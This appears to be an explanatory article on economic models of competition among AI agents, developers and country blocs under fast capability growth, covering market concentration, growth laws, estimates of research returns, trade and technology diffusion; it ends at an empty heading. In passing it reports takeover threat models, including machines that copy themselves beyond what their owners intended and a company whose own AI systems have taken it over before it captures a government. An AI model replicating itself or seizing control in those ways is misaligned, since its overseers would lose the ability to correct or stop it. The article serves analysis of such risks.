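# Economic models of competition among advanced AI agents under rapid capability growth

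## Who competes, and what counts as power

Economists use models of competition among advanced AI agents to study how income, resources and influence are divided when AI systems do much of an economy's work. Most of the parts come from older models of firms that copy one another until none earns an unusual profit, patent races in which one entrant takes everything, and poor countries that catch up with rich ones or fall further behind. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can buy, sell, negotiate or do research with little supervision. Unlike a human worker, it can run as many copies at once, and some of those copies may help design the next system. If capability also grows very fast, a small initial difference could matter far more than it did with steam engines or personal computers, or it could disappear sooner. The models predict different outcomes, largely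 because their assumptions about growth, copying and ownership differ.

### Agents, developers and blocs

The competitors in this literature come in three sizes, and writers do not always say which one they have in mind.

The smallest competitor is the single agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, give the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It has to find suppliers, set prices and deal with other people's agents. The next largest is the developer, the company or laboratory that trains and runs advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The largest is the bloc, a country or group of countries that an economic model treats as one competitor. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the research organization RAND, models a leader bloc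 and a follower bloc that each produce a single good from capital, human labor and AI.

A finding about market power at one level, whether agents, owners, countries or blocs, need not hold at another. Suppose a million agents sell bookkeeping, each with an equal share of the trade, and undercut one another until none makes a profit. No single agent has any power, but if all of them are copies of one model with one owner, customers face a single seller who can end the undercutting at any time. Separate owners do not guarantee competition either. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms held prices above the competitive level in repeated price-setting games, and they cite evidence from Germany's retail gasoline market, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Among countries and blocs, one country can hold nearly the whole industry while its developers compete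 fiercely, and two evenly matched blocs can each contain one firm with no domestic rival.

A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and some leading AI developers own almost none of the hardware they use. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five big American data-center companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic more than 1 million, but cloud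 companies owned virtually all of them. These figures imply that OpenAI was using roughly 9% of the world's AI computing power.

Ordinarily, a bloc's laws bind its developers, a developer directs its agents, and whatever an agent earns belongs to its owner. Control can fail at the agent level because, as Hadfield and Koh stress, developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimizing. They describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which some machines copy themselves faster than they should and buyers cannot reliably tell them from sound ones. The faulty machines spread until AI produces only more AI and human consumption falls to zero. In such a case the agents are competitors in their own right, even though they are legally owned. Sytsma's model excludes this case by assuming that advanced AI systems can be reliably deployed.

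### Shares, and the power to set terms

Power here means both a share of resources (income, capital, computing hardware) and the ability to set the terms on which others get what they need. The two often coincide, but not always. A firm with 3% of an industry's revenue can decide who stays in business if it is the only maker of a part that every rival uses, while a firm with 30% of the market for an interchangeable good can decide very little. Contracts between developers and cloud companies show how terms shift income. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and according to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million under revenue-sharing deals in 2025, or 8% of its revenue. OpenAI took 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's platform until a renegotiation in April 2026, and now takes none.

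This definition is relative, so a competitor can lose power while growing richer. If an economy grows tenfold while a follower's share falls from 50% to 10%, the follower has twice what it had before but much less influence. The definition also leaves out persuasion, legitimacy and legal authority. A government that owns no data centers can still tax, license or seize the ones on its territory. Finally, the definition describes what a competitor could do and doesn't predict what it will do. Sytsma similarly distinguishes a structural capacity for dominance from the political intent to use it.

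To describe a whole list of shares with one number, economists mostly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the recipe, which is to square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four equal sellers have 25% each, so the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one of the four has 70% and the others have 10% each, it is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200, because squaring gives the big firm nearly all the weight. A single seller scores 10,000, the maximum, and N equal sellers score 10,000/N. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives the number of equal sellers that would produce the same score, which is four in the first case and about 1.9 in the second. American competition authorities generally regard a market as moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated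 above that, so both examples are highly concentrated. The million bookkeeping agents score 0.01 if each has its own owner and 10,000 if they all have the same one.

The index is easy to calculate, but defining the market is harder. Snyder (2024), in the teaching note *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, points out that both market shares and the index depend on that definition. His example is Jeff Bezos, who told Congress in 2020 that Amazon accounted for less than 1% of a $25 trillion market, which covered all retail worldwide. Amazon's share of American online shopping would have been much larger. For AI, the index similarly depends on whether the competitors are companies or countries. If the four American companies other than Google split their 46 points evenly in the chip-ownership figures above, the five companies contribute about 1,150 points to the index (25² + 4 × 11.5²), which makes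 the field moderately concentrated if all other owners are small. If the five count as one American competitor, they contribute 71², or about 5,000.

The index also describes a market at only one point in time. A market whose leader changes every year can have the same score as one that the same firm always leads, even though that difference is most of what matters for lasting power.

### Costs, prices and returns

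A fixed cost is one that a firm pays once, however much it sells, and a marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. Training a model is mostly a fixed cost, and running it is mostly a marginal one. In an invented example, a developer spends $1 billion on training and then $1 on computing for each job the model does. The average cost per job is $11 after 100 million jobs and $1.10 after 10 billion.

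Under perfect competition, so many sellers offer the same thing that none can influence the price, and rivalry pushes it down to marginal cost. In the example, that would be $1, and the developer would never get its billion back. A monopoly is a market with one seller, which can charge more than marginal cost, though some buyers will then go without. An oligopoly has a few sellers, each large enough that it has to guess how the others will respond to its price.

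Economists use "rent" to mean income above what is needed to keep an input in use. It usually comes from scarcity. If a chip's owner would keep it running for $1 an hour but a shortage lets him charge $3, the extra $2 is rent. Much of the argument about who gains from AI is about which input will be scarce and who owns it.

Returns are decreasing when doubling the inputs less than doubles the output, and increasing when it more than doubles the output. Decreasing returns tend to help a follower, whose next dollar buys more progress than the leader's, while increasing returns tend to help the leader.

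### Will a lead erode or feed on itself?

Sytsma describes two expectations about advanced AI. The first is that AI will transform the economy but spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Economists call this spread diffusion, and it can happen through trade, imitation, publication, staff moves or theft. On this view, rivals invest and imitate, which erodes an early lead, and the open question is how long that takes. The second is that AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader make its lead permanent. Sytsma uses his own term, decisive economic advantage, for a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's gap.

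The second expectation has had prominent support inside the industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Anthropic pitch deck's claim that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It also quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. The paper calls this view the dominance doctrine. It also describes an extinction doctrine, whose adherents expect much the same pace of progress but doubt that the winner would stay in control of what it built.

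In a 1965 paper, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which progress accelerates because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, traced the idea to Good's paper in a 2013 technical report. In a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one project could come to dominate the world this way. The exchange was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

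The economist Robin Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves its own tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and sells almost nothing until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked whether anyone would invest in it. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in 1968. Engelbart had the right idea years early and a skilled group pursuing it, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

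Hanson also listed what decides how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. Leaks, common standards and dependence on one another's inputs keep competitors close together. Advantages that accumulate from one win to the next widen the gaps, as do designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several of his own, including the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. The two men largely agreed on the mechanism but disagreed about its strength. Hanson objected that for an AI to go from unimportant to world-beating in about a week, its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, far beyond what growth economists or most AI researchers would estimate. He added that many things in an economy speed each other up, and that the usual combined result is ordinary exponential growth. Yudkowsky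 answered that he had in mind some years of work up to a critical point and then a burst, and that a two-year burst would support his argument as well as a one-week burst.

The usual name for this outcome, a decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as a lead, technological or otherwise, "sufficient to enable" the leader "to achieve complete world domination". In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group page about Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. Even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold, it would have only a modest fraction of world output (10,000 times its budget is $10 trillion). He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing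 the world's resources. But if AI research capacity suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90% of them without having produced anything more. He concluded that very fast change, especially if unexpected, could bring a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI risk, argued that one group might be able to overpower the rest even if AI progress is gradual. In the industrial era, a technological lead of thirty years would probably have let one country do so. If AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. Leads of that length are common in technology today, and a secretive company might keep one for a few years.

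Some months later, he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the last step of his argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with thirty ideas its rivals lack is three years ahead if the rivals find ten ideas a year, but only about four months ahead if they find a hundred a year. When every project keeps its discoveries to itself, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed, just as the distance grows between two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp a few seconds apart. When most discoveries are public, the lead in time shrinks as general progress speeds up. "My original argument was wrong," he wrote, though he still held that a short lead would be enough for a project that managed to keep it.

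The part of the conclusion that Kokotajlo kept depends on the size of the competitor. He found that Christiano already thought a major country could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and doubted this only for smaller bodies such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that small bodies often gain control of large ones. He was picturing a company that uses better technology for lobbying and activism to take over a government from within, and usually a company that its own AI systems had already taken over. He also guessed that having 30% of the strategically relevant research inside one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

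## How the growth law decides whether a lead widens

Kokotajlo's two cars stay a few seconds apart while the distance between them grows. Whether two developers or two countries drift apart in the same way depends largely on how each one's growth responds to its own size. The simplest case has rivals that grow separately, without trading or copying from one another, and one equation covers them both:

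dy/dt = k·y^p

Here y is a competitor's level, which might be its output, its stock of machines or the capability of its AI systems, and dy/dt is how fast that level rises. Both rivals have the same constant k. The exponent p describes how growth depends on the level.

### Rivals that grow separately

Dividing both sides by y turns the speed into a percentage growth rate, k·y^(p−1). The ratio between the leader's level y₁ and the follower's level y₂ then grows at the difference between their two rates:

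growth rate of the ratio = k·(y₁^(p−1) − y₂^(p−1))

If p is 1, both terms in the bracket equal 1 and the ratio never changes. If p is below 1, the larger competitor has the lower percentage growth rate and the ratio shrinks towards one. If p is above 1, growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate rises over time. The larger competitor then has the higher percentage rate, and the ratio grows without limit.

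Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this to national economies. American output is about eight times British output, and that ratio will stay the same if both economies grow at the same exponential rate. If both follow the same superexponential law, the larger economy's share of their combined output approaches 100%.

With p = 1/2, the solution is y(t) = (√y₀ + kt/2)², where y₀ is the starting level. If k = 1 and the starting levels are 10 and 5, the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's falls from 2 at the start to 1.27 at t = 10 and 1.04 at t = 100. The absolute difference rises from 5 to about 98 over the same period, so a follower's share can approach the leader's even as the gap in units grows.

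With p = 2 the solution is y(t) = y₀/(1 − k·y₀·t). The same starting levels and k = 0.01 give these results:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 20 | 6.7 | 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 101 | 99% |

The leader's level goes to infinity at t = 10 and the follower's at t = 20. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before then. The follower's level nearly doubles in the meantime and would reach 10, the leader's starting level, at t = 10. The follower stays ten units of time behind. This delay is constant for every value of p, because two rivals under the same law go through the same levels at different times, but the size of the gap it produces between their levels depends on p.

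Rivals may also differ in k, because one turns its resources into growth more efficiently. When p is 1, the rival with the higher k eventually wins from any starting point. When p is 2, the rival with the larger product of k and starting level wins. At t = 5, a follower that starts at 5 with k = 0.03 draws level with the leader in the table, then overtakes it. So even under superexponential growth, a head start is decisive only if it outweighs the difference in efficiency.

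### Coexistence and takeover among molecules

Theorists of the origin of life use the same equation for molecules that copy themselves. In *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, Karev and Koonin (2013) solve a model by the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith in which each kind of molecule has its own k. The outcome is "survival of everybody" when the exponent is below 1, survival of the fittest when it equals 1, and "survival of the common" when it is above 1.

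Almost all the artificial replicators that chemists have studied grow with an exponent of about 1/2, which biologists call parabolic growth. A new copy tends to stick to the strand it came from, which slows further copying. This affects the most common kind more than the rare ones. Each kind's final share is proportional to k^(1/(1−p)), or k² when p is 1/2. If one of two molecules copies itself twice as fast as the other, it ends up with 80% of the population, whatever their starting numbers, and the slower one never disappears. Real populations are finite and subject to chance, but in the simulations in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, most kinds survived when populations were large and copying rates were similar.

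When molecules copy independently of one another, their numbers grow exponentially. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* describes how, if they all need the same limited resource, the kind with the greatest capacity for growth eventually drives out the rest.

Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed a way around this in the 1970s. In their hypercycle, several kinds of molecule form a ring, and each helps the next to copy itself. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes the hypercycle as the first attempt to explain how different replicators could coexist, though one that may fail for several reasons. Copying now depends on two molecules meeting, so growth rises roughly with the square of their number. The members of a ring keep each other going, but an established ring can shut out a new one that would have beaten it from an equal start. This happens because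 the new ring is rare, and rare rings grow slowly.

Karev and Koonin also solve the parabolic case for a population whose total size stays constant, which is closer to competition over a fixed market. The shares follow the same path as under free growth, only faster. But because the total is fixed, a competitor whose share falls also shrinks in absolute terms.

### Why AI might push the exponent above 1

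In today's economy a country can invest its output in more machines, but not in more workers. Doubling the machines for the same workforce less than doubles output, so growth through investment has an exponent below 1, about one third in textbook models. This is one reason such models predict that a poorer country will catch up if it invests the same share of its income.

Machines that can do any job would remove this brake. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains that a country that can build workers as well as factories can double both and so double its output. That makes p equal to 1. Epoch AI's modeling suggests that if general-purpose robots cost under $10,000 each, output would grow by about 30% a year. If the new workers also do research, each of them becomes more productive as their number rises,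 and p goes above 1. Most economists remain skeptical, and most of their models treat AI as a tool that complements human workers.

Human history offers a precedent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that over the past million years, the growth rate of the world's population had been roughly proportional to its size. That corresponds to p = 2. A larger population produced more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. According to 80,000 Hours, economic growth has been steady for about a century because population stopped rising in line with output, and AI workers could restore that link.

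Inside a developer the loop could run faster still, because new software needs no factories. Economists describe it with an equation that goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the developer's AI software, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort achieves when many researchers work at once; it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

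Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the developer run twice as many artificial researchers on the same hardware, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). This is the equation at the start of the section, with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or in the usual notation when r = λ/β is larger than 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent that is p here.)

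The returns parameter r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of the artificial workforce leads to more than one further doubling and progress accelerates, while if r is below 1, progress slows. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone and a software lead that widens by itself therefore both require r above 1.

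How fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, as well as on their ratio. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three subfields of AI and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half.

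The average λ of 1.40 is odd, because Ord and others assume that λ cannot exceed 1, meaning that twice the effort should at most double the pace. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17.

### How large is r?

The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is the growth rate of efficiency (the work that a given amount of computing yields) divided by the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is slightly above 1.

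Earlier estimates fall on both sides of 1. Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 for computer chess, and Davidson and Houlden got 1.2 for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill got 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

If β is 1, an r of 1.07 makes p equal to 1.07, so the growth rate rises by only about 5% with each doubling of software quality, and the gap between competitors widens slowly. If r is 1.89 instead, the growth rate rises by about 85% with each doubling.

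Tadepalli also argues that efficiency is only half of the condition. If AI systems become more efficient but still cannot do some research tasks, the human staff who do those tasks limit the pace of research. If AI systems learn every task but become no more efficient, the developer has to spread the same chips over more work. Capability therefore has to meet its own threshold of 1, and Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 suggests that it probably does.

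He then drew values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading that number as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

These figures describe research that AI systems mostly do by themselves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI and calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, so the feedback is still too weak, though they see signs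 that it is getting stronger.

AI might become much better at improving algorithms without improving as fast at other work. A developer with such AI could pull far ahead on research benchmarks while its share of income hardly changed.

The main dispute about r concerns computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the supply of chips is fixed and every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra artificial researchers will mostly wait for chips.

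Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labor can replace computing power and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labor and computing power are strong substitutes, so more labor can make up for a shortage of chips. In the second model, which accounts for experiments having to grow with the largest AI systems, they are strong complements, so extra labor achieves very little without extra chips.

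Chan and colleagues regard the question as open. Better algorithms alone don't settle it, because they cut the cost of training the frontier system and the cost of the experiments by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict a good deal about large systems from very small ones, and better prediction methods would reduce the need for big tests.

Chan and colleagues also list reasons why estimates of r from past data could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly in the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from chips, in which case the true r would be lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise the estimated r. On present evidence, r could be above or below 1. If chips are the bottleneck, a software lead cannot widen by itself, and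 the gap between developers will depend mainly on who can get more hardware.

### What a lead in time is worth

People in the industry usually state leads in months. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of T months means the leader is 2^(T/D) times as capable as its rival. With a six-month lead, the leader is 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles once a year and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

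Recent trends fall near the lower end of that range. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take humans. According to figures in Tadepalli's paper, this horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so a six-month lead corresponds to a time horizon about 2.6 times as long.

When progress speeds up, a six-month lead becomes a larger advantage. 80,000 Hours reports that the number of AI systems a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year, and that Tom Davidson of Forethought thought an intelligence explosion would most likely compress three years of progress into one. If the number triples each year, a developer with a six-month lead can run 1.7 times as many systems as its rival on the same chips. With three years of progress per year, it could run 5.2 times as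 many, and with ten, which Davidson considered possible, about 240 times as many.

The growth figures of Chan and colleagues show how such a gap could open. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and each begins to accelerate when it fully automates its research. When the leader reaches that point, its software is about 2.5 times as good as the follower's. Some 17 months later it is about 50 times as good, although the follower is still exactly six months behind. This assumes that r stays well above 1 throughout and that neither developer learns from the other. Any diffusion of knowledge between them would shorten the delay.

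A ratio of capabilities also depends on the scale used to measure them, while a lead in months does not. Ord's example is the Elo rating in chess, which is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength. If two players' strength grows at the same exponential rate, the ratio of their strengths stays fixed while the ratio of their Elo ratings approaches one. The exponent p changes with the scale too, so it is informative about power only when y is a quantity that matters in itself, such as income or the number of workers that the AI systems can replace.

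Ord focuses on how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. A new AI system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help develop its successor, and large training runs can take three months or more. He proves that capability can go to infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks this is very unlikely and expects some minimum delay to remain.

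If growth in the p = 2 example happens in steps of one time unit instead of continuously, each step adds 0.01·y² to a competitor's level y. At t = 10 the leader's level is then 61 instead of infinite, and the ratio of its level to the follower's is 6.5. By t = 15 the ratio is close to 10,000. A fixed generation time therefore keeps the leader's level finite and delays the divergence, but doesn't prevent it.

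Ord thinks it plausible that growth goes through several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI systems take over the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes superexponential. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until it levels off. If two rivals followed this path, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would stay constant in the first phase, grow in the second, hold steady at a much larger value in the third, and shrink as growth ends.

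### What happens at a ceiling

Growth has to level off at some point. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. 80,000 Hours expects the software loop to fade fairly quickly, but growth based on robots and factories could continue for much longer.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a research frontier that gets harder to push as capability approaches it. His threshold number compares the boost that better AI gives to research with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, each development cycle amplifies small gains from the one before. Close to the frontier, the number falls towards zero and the amplification stops. In one scenario with invented parameters, three laboratories share little with one another. The leader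 starts at the threshold and the others below it, and the gaps between their capabilities gradually widen.

A ceiling on capability eventually undoes most of the widening that the exponent causes. Suppose the rivals in the p = 2 example cannot exceed a level of 1,000, and their growth is multiplied by (1 − y/1000) so that it slows as they get near. The leader passes 900 at about t = 10.6, when the follower's level is 10.5. The ratio between them peaks soon afterwards at a little over 90. The leader then almost stops growing, while the follower goes through the same steep rise ten time units after the leader did. At t = 20.6 the follower also passes 900, and the ratio is down to 1.1.

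The ratio in this example stays above 10 from about t = 9 to t = 19, roughly as long as the follower's original delay. By the same reasoning, a developer that is six months ahead when a steep rise begins would have an overwhelming advantage for about six months, until its rival caught up.

This holds only if both rivals face the same ceiling. Ord lists several ceilings that growth could hit first, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data and the particular system that began the process. If the follower's system levels off lower than the leader's, the gap remains. Burtsev adds that a new architecture or a theoretical breakthrough can move the frontier outward and start another round of amplification, so the leader may begin growing again before the follower catches up.

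A ceiling on software does not equalize other resources either. Two developers with equally good algorithms still differ in power if one has ten times as many chips. A leader that wants to stay ahead therefore has to use its temporary lead to acquire something a rival cannot get just by catching up in capability. It might buy scarce assets, tie customers to long contracts or use force.

Forethought considers whether a country could become dominant by seizing resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would dominate economically even if every rival later matched its technology. It is uncertain whether a leading country could seize more than its proportionate share, for instance whether one with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the resources. If it could not, expansion into space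 would let an already dominant country keep its position but would not make any other country dominant.

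## How trade and copying let followers keep up

The growth equation in the previous section assumes that each rival grows in isolation. In practice, countries and companies buy from one another, hire one another's staff and study one another's products, which ties a follower's growth to the leader's. In an analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson leaves war aside and examines whether one country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output by growing faster than the rest. He starts with isolated economies and then adds the links between them one at a time. He calls the analysis speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

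### Trade makes the bloc the unit that grows

When two countries trade freely, the growth of each depends on their combined output, so the larger trading bloc has the advantage of size. The United States produces about 25% of world output. Suppose it stops trading, the countries producing the other 75% trade among themselves, and both sides grow superexponentially with an exponent of 2. By the time the rest of the world has grown tenfold, American output has risen by only 43%, and its share has fallen below 5%. Davidson's first condition is therefore that the leader, alone or with its partners, starts with more than half of world output. A country with 25% would also find it hard to bargain its way to a majority, because without a deal its share of world output would become negligible.

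Davidson thinks a leader in AI could meet this condition. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by the same factor, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce more than 70% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce just over half.

A bloc with a bare majority increases its share slowly, though. If one bloc starts with 51% of world output and another with 49%, then under the same growth law the larger bloc has 58% of the total once its output has grown tenfold, 84% after hundredfold growth and 98% after thousandfold growth. If growth hits a ceiling early, the smaller bloc keeps a substantial share.

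The equation also treats output as a single good. An economy needs chips, robots, solar panels and thousands of other specialized goods, and no country makes all of them. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would cause large losses, and supposes that it cuts every country's output to a third. He argues that very fast growth makes such a loss bearable. When output doubles every 30 years, as it has in recent history, recovery takes about 48 years. If output doubles every year, recovery takes 19 months, and if it doubles every week, 11 days. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

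This reply assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output, and a break in trade cuts its output to a third of what it was and everyone else's to a half. The two sides then produce equal amounts, and the leader no longer has a majority. A country that designs advanced chips but depends on foreign machines and factories to make them might well lose more than its partners.

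### Copying, and the effort to prevent it

Davidson is most uncertain about diffusion, in which followers copy technology that a leader had to discover. Japan and South Korea grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technologies, and by 2022 output per person was about $47,000 in both, against $52,000 in the United States. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. To copy a physical product such as a robot, a follower only needs to obtain one and take it apart.

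The leading country's own firms have little reason to stop followers from keeping up. An American firm that sells new technology abroad keeps the revenue, while the country as a whole ends up with a smaller share of future output. If the firm doesn't sell, a competitor can make the sale instead. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would therefore have to ban many sales that make the country richer.

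Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default because the thinking that AI systems supply is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In his example, American AI systems teach workers in existing German factories to build new kinds of robots. If only one American company sells such systems, it can charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain. If several compete, the German manufacturers might get most of the gain. In both cases the robots are in Germany, where they can build the next generation. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could buy up the factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreign companies copy the technology.

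He can still imagine a leader trying to block diffusion. A small group that had seized power in a coup might do so, with obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy. An alliance of the United States and its partners might also do so to outgrow authoritarian countries, and an equivalent alliance led by China might try too. He regards American export controls on AI chips as an early step in that direction.

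### A majority that can split again

A majority that excludes others also sets a precedent that could be used against its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Under superexponential growth, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody excludes anybody.

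Foresight doesn't protect everyone, however. Assume that people join a majority only if they expect to survive every later split. Two people are safe from each other, because neither is a majority alone. In a group of three, two can exclude the third and are then safe. In a group of four, it takes three people to exclude anyone, and one of those three would be excluded next. That person refuses to join, so the four stay together. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are stable. Among 100 people, a bloc of 51 would not form, but a bloc of 64 could exclude the other 36 and then remain stable.

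Davidson gives several reasons why the precedent might not deter a bloc. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. AI might let them make binding promises not to split. A common ideology such as democracy might unite them, with no comparable cause to unite a smaller group later. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the last two reasons the most convincing. An alliance of countries has no government above it, so it would have to rely on ideology or binding promises.

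He concludes that the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. It would also need to produce a majority of world output and be willing to accept lower output for a while. He does not know whether any country will make that effort.

A country that did outgrow the rest could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, as the previous section described, because followers can't copy territory the way they copy technology. Other countries would have good reason to resist such a claim if they expected it, though the leader might be able to credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

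### Could a single company do it?

A company can coordinate more easily than a country can, and it can refuse any sale that would help its rivals. In an appendix, Davidson describes how a company might outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. To get one, it might gain a temporary lead by automating its research before anyone else, then extend that lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable regulation or sabotaging competitors.

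The company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, because thinking alone does not produce goods. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of machines that can build more machines and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the stock doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, more than everyone else has. If it doubles once a year, as Davidson estimated it would just after AI matches human workers, it reaches only $1.7 trillion.

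He later added that rapid doubling is more plausible because an intelligence explosion in software would come first, so the company would probably have much better AI by then. The length of the monopoly matters just as much. With monthly doubling but a monopoly of only six months, the company ends up with $64 trillion, about 14% of the total. It would also have to keep its government from intervening, even though the company's industrial strength could be turned into military power. Davidson considers the whole scenario plausible but unlikely.

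### Would secrets still leak?

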